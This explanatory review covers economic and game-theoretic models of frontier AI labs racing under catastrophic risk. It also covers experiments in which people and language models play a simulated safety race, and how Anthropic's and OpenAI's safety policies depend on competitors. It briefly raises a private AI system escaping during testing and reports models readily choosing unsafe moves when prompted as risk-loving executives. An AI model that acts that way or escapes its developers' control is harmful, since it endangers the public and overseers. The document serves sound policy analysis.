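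Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario and used them as inputs. The model uses them to calculate the results for the common rule and for other numbers of labs.

### Compute, capability, safety and danger

In the model, each lab's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, a lab puts 50 percent of it into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares these assumptions with Anthropic's accounts. Paying customers got at most 27 to 38 percent of the company's compute spending, and safety got about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. The assumed safety share looks about right, but the research share may be too low.

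A lab that halves its research share, from 50 to 25 percent, finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the pace depends on the square root of research compute, and because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Safety knowledge builds up and lowers the danger at every later level of capability. At the 5 percent share, a year of safety research cuts that danger by about 64 percent. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute because a lab also learns from watching its models in use, so doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

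At full speed, state hazard (from models already in use) and step hazard (from building stronger ones) contribute equally. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, which a racing lab crosses in the last three months. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent.

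### The value of a month

Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month.

At full speed, an extra month of safety learning removes 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard, and an extra month of exposure to existing models adds 2.6. The net value of a month is therefore 8.3 points, with the small discrepancy due to rounding. If all the labs finished one month later, H would fall from 1.39 to about 1.30, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

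Each further month of delay reduces the danger by less, because safety knowledge has already removed much of it. Once the labs have slowed to a 69-month path, one more month removes only 0.25 percent. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and they would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### When a racing lab stops speeding up

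At the end of the period, every lab keeps a business, and one lab also wins a prize, which is commercial leadership. Gan sets the prize at three times the value of one of these businesses. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and all the businesses. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning, but a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance.

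Suppose one of three evenly matched labs delays finishing by a month. Its chance of winning drops from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which lowers its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. Waiting another month for the money lowers it by another 0.25 percent, at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, for a total loss of 2.75 percent. Finishing later makes the lab's own models less dangerous, but they account for only a third of the industry's danger, so the delay yields only a third of the value of a month. The delay is worthwhile only if that third exceeds 2.75 percent, so the value of a month must exceed 8.25 percent.

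In general, racing labs stop speeding up when the value of a month reaches

N r + k(N − 1)p

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate (not the returns to research, as in the feedback-loop model). The contest sensitivity k measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and p is the prize's share of everything the labs could earn together. With three labs, r is 0.25 percent, k is 0.075 and p is 0.5. This gives 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

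If a common rule delays every lab by a month, no lab's chance of winning changes. Together the labs avoid the whole hazard and lose only the 0.25 percent from waiting, so they gain from slowing down until the value of a month falls to 0.25 percent. That is one thirty-third of the value at which racing labs stop slowing down.

### From one lab to five

An extra lab raises the threshold because each lab then counts a smaller fraction of the danger it creates and has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize share p falls, since every new lab adds another business to the total, but k(N − 1)p still rises.

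| | Threshold (percent a month) | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Five racing labs | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Gan chose k so that three labs would put 50 percent of their compute into research, so the row for three labs reproduces the inputs. The results for four and five labs are identical because in both cases the labs have no more compute to move into research. They reserve 5 percent for safety and use the other 95 percent for research, which leaves none for serving customers. Real labs need revenue to pay for chips, so 14.6 months is an extreme case.

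With one lab, N − 1 is zero, so the contest disappears and the threshold is r. A single lab would therefore behave as it would under the common rule. Adding a second lab raises the risk from 6 to 53 percent, by far the largest increase from any added lab in the model. Merging four labs into three would lower the risk by only 6 percentage points.

This conclusion assumes a patient owner who cares only about expected wealth, believes the danger is real and has no foreign rival. A less patient owner, who discounted the future by 9 percent a year instead of 3, would finish in 55 months and accept a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. With a discount rate of 33 percent a year, the owner would accept a 33 percent chance. Someone who thought the danger was exaggerated, or who wanted the power the technology brings, could go even faster.

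The common rule is best for the labs but not necessarily for everyone. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry, which would justify going slower, and what customers lose by waiting for better AI, which would justify going faster.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

If only one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule and its rivals respond in their own interest, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

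Most of this comes from the restrained lab's own models. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent research, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent. The rivals slow to 35 percent because they effectively have one fewer competitor. Each now has almost an even chance of winning, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, and an extra month's head start adds about 2.3 percent to its expected payoff instead of 2.5 percent.

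Milder restraint has less effect. A single lab cutting its research share to 10 percent would lower the risk to 68 percent, and all three making the same cut would lower it to 52 percent. If the prize were smaller than Gan assumes, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

A promise by all three to go slowly would not hold in the model, because each could gain by breaking it. But the labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh can change speed at any time in response to a rival.

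### Why labs give back some of the gain from safety

Gan also raises the safety share at every lab and lets the labs choose their research share again. With a safety share of 10 percent, racing labs increase research from 50 to 59 percent of their compute, and the risk falls to 67.5 percent. With a safety share of 25 percent, they put all their remaining compute into research, and the risk is 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4 percent.

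The labs speed up because delay has become less useful. Once safety research has removed some of the danger, another month of it removes less, while a month's head start is worth as much as before. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise research to 61 percent of compute, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. The faster pace cancels about a quarter of the reduction in this case, and up to a third in Gan's other cases with more productive safety research. An agreement that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, like the White House accord of September 2026, could therefore lower the risk without slowing the race.

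Unlike the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the labs here don't choose how much to spend on safety, so this model cannot show whether competition makes them spend less. If they could choose, they would move all their customer compute into safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. In Gan's companion paper, a regulator chooses safety spending for a single lab. By moving compute from customers to safety, much of it early on, the regulator can cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent without changing the lab's pace. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service. Early spending works best because what the lab learns about safety then protects every later model.

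### Publishing every finding

In Gan's idealised form of open source, all the labs share one frontier, so a lab can't get ahead of its rivals by doing more research. This removes the 7.5 percent that the contest adds to the threshold.

If only the contest were removed, the threshold would be 0.75 percent and the labs would finish in 55 months at a 12 percent risk. Full publication slows them further, to the pace they would choose under the common rule. When the labs have separate frontiers, each gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner but counts only a third of the danger it adds. Publication gives them a shared frontier, where a lab's research brings the finish forward by only a third as much, so the benefit also falls to a third.

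The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses a similar argument for requiring labs to publish the results of a minimum amount of safety research. A company that secretly used the compute meant for safety on capability research would supply all the compute itself but share the benefits with all its competitors. The group favours publishing all AI research only under an international agreement, because if American labs did so alone, Chinese labs would get the findings too. It notes, though, that secrecy is worth less if Chinese companies would steal the findings anyway.

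Partial publication has a weaker effect. A lab that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, and research kept private gives labs a reason to race again. Labs also gain the most from secrecy when they make a major discovery, which is when publication would matter most.

### What changes when the danger is lower

The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent, the 18 months and the three companies "for the sake of example". It also guessed that independent risk assessors and a legal limit on risk could reduce the chance to about 40 percent. Gan used that guess to set the productivity of safety research, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect. But these measures would also push companies to use safer designs and better monitoring. If safer designs and monitoring account for part of the improvement, Gan's model overstates what delay alone can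 achieve.

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is also the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate for an AI takeover by 2100. The model still has three labs that put half their compute into research.

| | 75 percent at full speed | 25 percent at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Value of a month when racing | 8.3% | 1.7% |
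| Research share without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Research share if each lab counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Part of the extra risk due to the contest | 65% | 44% |

In the 75 percent case, removing the contest lowers the risk by 63 points. Keeping the contest but making each lab count all the danger from its own research lowers it by 42. These reductions add up to more than the 69-point difference between racing and the common rule because the contest and the hazard externality, the danger to others that each lab ignores, make each other stronger. The last row therefore averages the results of removing the contest first and removing it second. The contest matters more when the danger is high, and the externality matters more when the danger is low.

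If the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a contest. In surveys, AI researchers have given median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although these do not assume a full-speed race, which should make a catastrophe more likely.

### Faster progress, shared chips and foreign rivals

The race may also be shorter than 18 months. If AI fully automates coding during 2027 and beats top experts before 2028, as Lifland and colleagues think it may, the race would last less than a year. Below about 13 months, no value of k makes labs settle at 50 percent research. The same danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month spent at a given level adds more risk. If Gan keeps k at 0.075 and sets the full-speed period to nine months, the labs put all their compute into research and face a 77 percent risk.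 With a 36-month period, they put 33 percent into research and face a 66 percent risk.

The 69-month path depends on compute doubling every six months for almost six years, which would multiply it by about 2,900. A lab can finish with only 0.06 percent of its compute in research because, by month 58, that share contains as many chips as half of its original stock. Anthropic's compute spending did double about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, but Gan calls that a fast case.

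Each new lab in the model also brings its own compute. If four labs had to share the chips of the original three, Gan's formulas would give a finish in about 16 months and a risk of about 79 percent. With five labs, the finish would take about 17 months and the risk would fall to about 77 percent, because spreading the same chips over more frontiers slows all of them. This calculation keeps safety at 5 percent of compute, so it leaves out the shift from safety to speed that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found.

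These results also assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own danger, a newcomer does not reduce the fraction that the others count. The threshold then peaks at 8.3 percent with three labs and falls to 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, so each lab slows down a little. But the total risk still rises, to about 87 percent with five labs, because five somewhat slower labs create more danger than three faster ones.

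Foreign competition limits how much of the common rule's benefit one country could get. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a foreign rival starts six months behind, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from what it learns from the leader. If the leader stopped, the rival would lose most of that help and need 12 months to catch up. If a country's labs took 69 months instead of 18, it would lose its lead long before they finished. With the delay limited to 12 months, the best common rule takes 30 months and lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent, not counting any danger from the rival's own models. When Gan counts that danger, a monthly limit on risk at the leading labs makes their models safer but raises the world's total risk, because the limit slows the leader most near the end, when a rival that catches up would also have highly capable AI.

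## When rivals slow down without being forced

In Gan's model, a promise by all the labs to go slowly would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it. But at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, though an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and conclude that each lab would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

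### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice even against a rival that has stopped. Racing for a prize makes sense if a disaster is unlikely, but less sense as the risk grows, because a disaster would ruin the winner too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, works out how likely a disaster has to be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma.

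Suppose two sides can each build a superintelligence or hold off. Winning is worth 10, losing to the other side's AI is worth −10, and if the winner loses control of its AI, both sides get −90. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. If neither builds, both get 0. With a 5 percent chance of losing control, one side can expect on average:

| 5 percent chance of losing control | Rival holds off | Rival builds |
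|---|---|---|
| Hold off | 0 | −14 |
| Build | 5 | −4.5 |

Building is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20 percent chance of losing control, the payoffs become:

| 20 percent chance of losing control | Rival holds off | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold off | 0 | −26 |
| Build | −10 | −18 |

A side that builds alone now has an 80 percent chance of 10 and a 20 percent chance of −90, for an average of −10. It therefore does better by holding off if its rival also holds off, but building is still better if the rival builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria, one in which both sides build and one in which neither does, and both sides prefer the second.

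With these payoffs, the game changes at a 10 percent chance of losing control. If losing control were only as bad as winning is good, it would change at 50 percent. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. Ash thinks nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons and keep them for retaliation, whereas building a superintelligence already amounts to using it. The post argues that most people think extinction would be much worse than victory would be good, which lowers the probability at which the game changes. But one reader pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning very highly.

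The post is also correct that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but the fear of losing still affects how much a side has to trust its rival. In the 20 percent example, holding off is the better bet if the rival is at least 44 percent likely to hold off too. If losing were worth −30 instead of −10, the rival would have to be at least 62 percent likely to hold off. Close to the crossover, a side needs even more trust. With a 12 percent chance of losing control and the original payoffs, it should hold off only if it is more than 81 percent sure that its rival will too.

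### Two firms that can change speed

In the tables, each side chooses once, but real labs can watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, and the risk grows with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

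The paper compares two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms advance at speed g when they are level with each other and with safety, so that safety keeps up. If they are slightly ahead of safety, they pause until it catches up. If one firm falls behind, it races until it draws level, while the leader decides when to slow down and let the follower catch up.

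Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. (These are continuous growth rates, so they can be added and subtracted.) If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 10 percent a year. If safety improves half as fast as the firms can advance (g = 0.5) and both firms pace, each firm's profit grows by 5 percent a year and there is no danger.

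Racing therefore brings 5 percentage points of extra growth, at the price of a hazard. With a discount rate of 15 percent, a firm that now earns 1 a year values joint pacing at

1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10

To keep the example simple, let the hazard be the same at any distance above safety. It then works like an addition to the discount rate, because it is the chance that the profits stop. A hazard of 8 percent a year makes joint racing worth

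1 / (0.15 + 0.08 − 0.10) = 7.7

At 2 percent, racing would be worth 14.3. The two strategies are equally good at a hazard of 5 percent, and in general pacing is better if the hazard exceeds

(1 − g) × (growth in profit from joint progress at full speed)

The faster an industry grows, the greater the risk of disaster must be for rivals to slow down voluntarily. If joint progress doubled profits every year, the hazard rate would have to exceed about 35 percent a year, which means a 29 percent chance of disaster within a year.

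### Why both firms may still race

At a hazard of 8 percent, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but this alone does not make pacing an equilibrium. If the rival kept to speed g no matter what, a firm would go at full speed, because its profit growth would rise from 5 to 15 percent a year, and that gain of 10 points exceeds the hazard of 8. The pacing strategy deters this because a rival following it starts racing as soon as it falls behind. The firm that sped up then gains no lasting lead and ends up in a race worth 7.7, instead of joint pacing worth 10.

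A race can also continue because each firm expects the other to keep racing. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead and believes its rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to speed g, the leader would give up 10 points of growth a year to remove a hazard of only 8 percent, and only until the rival caught up. After that, the danger would depend on the rival's more advanced model. The leader therefore keeps racing.

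In this example, the hazard determines which of the two strategies can be an equilibrium:

| Hazard when racing | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent a year | Racing only |
| 5 to 10 percent | Racing and pacing |
| Above 10 percent | Pacing only |

The upper limit is (1 − g) times the growth a firm gets from its own progress, which here is half of 20 percent, or 10 percent. Above it, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so neither firm can expect the other to race forever. Between the two limits, the same firms facing the same danger may pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. A small loss can be enough to keep them racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slowed down alone until its rival drew level would earn only 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout.

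Faster safety progress lowers both limits, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety improved at 80 percent of the firms' top speed instead of 50 percent, one limit would fall from 5 to 2 percent and the other from 10 to 4 percent.

Whether the firms pace also depends on how far ahead of safety they start. If they are far ahead, they have to pause for a long time, with dangerous models in use, before they can pace without risk. At a hazard of 8 percent, they would accept a pause of up to about 2.3 years. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, both firms would do better by racing, even though they would have paced if they had started level with safety.

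The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, which may be its least realistic assumption. If one lab believes the hazard is 8 percent and its rival believes it is 2 percent, the rival values racing at 14.3 and pacing at 10, so it races. The first lab can't deter it by threatening to race too, because the rival already prefers a race. On the other hand, firms in the model care only about their own profits, and a lab that also cared about harm to others would be more willing to slow down.

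### When the first to finish takes everything

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model first released in December 2025. In it, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy gets nearly everything. If the AI is misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 1,000. The expected cost of catastrophe is then 200 per player. If the AI is worth 100, the player who deploys it can expect 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. The player who waits gets no prize but still bears the expected catastrophe cost of 200, so its expected payoff is −200, which is worse than deploying.

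The 200 appears in both payoffs and cancels out. A player will deploy as soon as the AI is worth more than 12.5, but can expect a net gain only if it is worth more than 262.5. The range between these values is Tan's "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the threshold for a net gain to 512.5 but leaves the threshold for deploying at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without delaying deployment.

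Players who think their AI is safer than their rivals' have even more reason to hurry. If a player gives its own AI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, letting the rival go first adds 100 to the expected loss from catastrophe. The player would then deploy even if the AI were worth nothing. This motive grows stronger the more the player fears a catastrophe.

Tan's result depends on his assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys straight away with the same chance of catastrophe. This corresponds to the right-hand column of the stag hunt table, where the rival builds. Catastrophe accounts for −18 in both of that column's payoffs, so it cancels when the player compares them, as it does in Tan's model. It affects the decision only in the left-hand column, where the rival holds off, a possibility Tan leaves out. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham,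 Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. He argues that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, and that once a race is under way, each player has to assume the other will keep accelerating.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are also already racing, but they can still slow down because a firm that falls behind can catch up and no one wins permanently. This is closer to the current situation among the American labs, where Claude Fable 5.2's lead lasted about a week. Tan's model would fit better if an intelligence explosion gave the first lab a decisive lead, because a rival's threat to race in response would come too late.

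The two views also lead to different predictions about a smaller AI disaster. Tan expects such a disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In the stag hunt, both sides would lose their reason to build alone if the disaster convinced them that the chance of losing control was 20 percent rather than 5.

Tan suggests changing the payoffs instead, by sharing the prize or penalizing whoever deploys an unsafe AI. In the numerical example, the loser would have to receive about 49 percent of the prize for the players to wait as long as is best for them jointly. A penalty would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to have the same effect, and Tan admits that no company or government could put up that much money.

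### What rivals should know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about one another's capabilities. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, labs find restraint harder if they hide their internal models. The results differ mostly because the players can do different things with the information.

In the 2013 model, a team can use what it knows about a rival to decide how many precautions to drop, but it can't respond if the rival later speeds up or slows down. Since even the smallest advantage wins, a team that learns its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model includes luck, found that disclosure reduces competition when teams learn they are far apart and increases it when they learn they are close.

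Fudenberg and Koh's firms use information to check whether the other is still pacing. Suppose both keep new models private for a fixed time before deploying them. A firm that breaks away can then race unnoticed for that long, and it keeps the lead it builds even if its rival races afterwards. Pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. In the example with limits of 5 and 10 percent, their formula gives:

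| Hazard when racing | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5.2 percent a year | 5 months |
| 6 percent | 2.1 years |
| 8 percent | 8.2 years |

At 10 percent or above, pacing can last no matter how long the delay is. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. It also matters more when everything moves faster. If every rate in the example, including the discount rate, were ten times as high, the delays would be a tenth as long, and the 2.1 years would become two and a half months. This part of the model assumes that a private AI system is harmless until its developer deploys it, so it leaves out the risk that the system escapes during testing.

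Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an evaluator like METR working inside the company. An evaluator might avoid the danger in the 2013 model by reporting whether a lab is keeping its promised pace without revealing exactly how far ahead or behind it is.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that cannot restart after stopping and that learn of a rival's decision to stop after a random delay. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they stop at or before a definite point, though they may go further than a monopolist would. If they learn slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would fall behind long before its rival noticed and stopped too.

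The paper then adds doubt about whether the rival would ever stop. In one example, the hazard is very high and each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes three years on average to arrive, the firms can agree on a date and both stop, because waiting to check on the other would be too dangerous. If the news takes one year, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither does, and the race ends in disaster. If it takes six months, a firm can risk stopping first, since a willing rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, even if a larger one would help.

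Tan expects monitoring to help early in a race and hurt near the end. A leader has time to work on safety if it can see that its rival is years away. But a developer that is behind may deploy an unsafe system in desperation when it sees that the leader is about to finish.

### People in a simulated race

Few researchers have tested these ideas on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They played in pairs, and each person ran a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, worth 1 step, and an unsafe one, worth 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The expected length was therefore nine rounds, and the actual average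 was 9.6.

The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round, and an unsafe move always earned more than a safe one. But a winner who had made unsafe moves risked a setback that would make them lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of unsafe moves, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

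Even players in the 90 percent group were strongly tempted to make an unsafe move. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose safe moves would tie and get 59 points each. If one of them made a single unsafe move, that player would win outright, with a setback risk of only 10 percent, and could expect about 99 points. If both always made unsafe moves, each could expect only 7. In the 10 percent group, however, two players who always made unsafe moves could expect 61 points each, slightly more than if both had been safe, so that group had little reason to cooperate on safety.

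After the first round, players chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found practically no difference. Their prediction that a person's general appetite for risk would matter also failed.

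They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players and found that the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. Among players who had just made a safe move, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. This fits earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which many people copied what the other player did.

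The finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. A player who would choose the unsafe move half the time when level would choose it about 57 percent of the time when one step behind. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move. After a round in which both players had been unsafe, the estimate went the other way, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

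### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) repeated the race with AI models in place of people. Seven models played two-company races under the same rules, with 60 records of play for each model. In the first five rounds, people had chosen the unsafe move 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

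Each model played much more uniformly than the human players did. Claude Opus 5 almost always made unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. This policy makes sense for a player whose opponent thinks the same way, because the 10 percent group is the only one where two unsafe companies do better than two safe ones. People couldn't count on their opponents to think as they did, and they responded far less to the level of risk.

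Two OpenAI models also played 180 races with three, four or five companies. The share of unsafe moves did not rise steadily with the number of companies:

| | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

These races can't isolate the effect of an extra competitor, because adding a company also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions.

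GPT-5-nano showed some sign of the falling-behind effect. It made unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the difference was only 3 percentage points. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to act as a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, and it made unsafe moves 63 percent of the time in the lead and 50 percent in last place. This may be because unsafe moves are faster, so a company that makes many of them is more likely to be leading.

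Instructions had much larger effects than position. Telling a model to play the most risk-loving executive instead of the most cautious one raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The wording of the instruction could decide the result of a simulated AI race.

Models may also play without fully understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The stronger models may do much better, but they did not take the same test.

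### From games to companies

These games differ most from the AI industry in that no player can cause a shared catastrophe. After a setback, the winner loses its earnings but the loser keeps what it has. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that would ruin everyone, which separates the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma. An experiment could test this by wiping out both players' earnings whenever either one had a setback.

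The players were also anonymous strangers who could not talk to each other and were playing for a bonus of at most £5. Lab leaders know one another, answer to boards and investors, and can negotiate. They know much less about the risk they face than the players, who saw theirs on their screens as an exact percentage.

Copying a rival is the result most likely to carry over to labs, because it also appears in many other repeated games. If labs do copy each other, a visible cut in safety at one could spread to the others, and so could visible restraint. But the experiment did not vary the rival's moves independently, so part of the apparent copying could come from both players responding to the same history.

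## What developers have done under competition

Players in the race experiments tended to copy their rival's last move. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety policy for dangerous models, and under all three policies, the company's safeguards can also depend on what other developers do.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that omits this commitment.

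Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic thought this could leave the world less safe. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", but gave up the commitment because it considered the situation likely enough to prepare for.

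Gan's model supports only part of this argument. One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule would, but it still lowers the risk of catastrophe. A pause can make things worse only if the careful lab's frontier work helps its rivals avoid a disaster, for example by producing safety research they can use.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that have less to do with rivals. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. One company might also be unable to build some safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A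 developer with no rivals would have had the same problems, although it could have waited longer for solutions.

One executive put more weight on competition. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The company had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But the post concedes that people could easily have thought the promise was binding.

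Whether or not Anthropic broke a promise, its rivals could not have relied on this commitment. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, convincing commitments slow rivals, but a commitment that a lab can withdraw before it takes effect is not convincing.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has three commitments that depend on competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

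| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make this argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
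| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the race models predict some of the deepest cuts in safety. Anthropic could hardly have claimed a significant lead in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead for about a week. Its promise to delay until its safeguards match its competitors' no longer applies if even one competitor has weak safeguards.

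Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause, though it would have that freedom without any policy. It now also publishes nonbinding safety goals and reports its progress on them. It met two within six weeks. One was to launch several ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

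### Rivals in OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI announced its clause about rivals in April 2025, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The full *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

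The last condition prevents a spiral, because it lets a careful company weaken its safeguards towards those of the least careful one, but not below them. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60 percent. OpenAI could go as low as 61 percent if it judged the extra risk to be small enough. A rival with the same clause couldn't use it to go below 60 percent, because its safeguards would have to stay stronger than OpenAI's.

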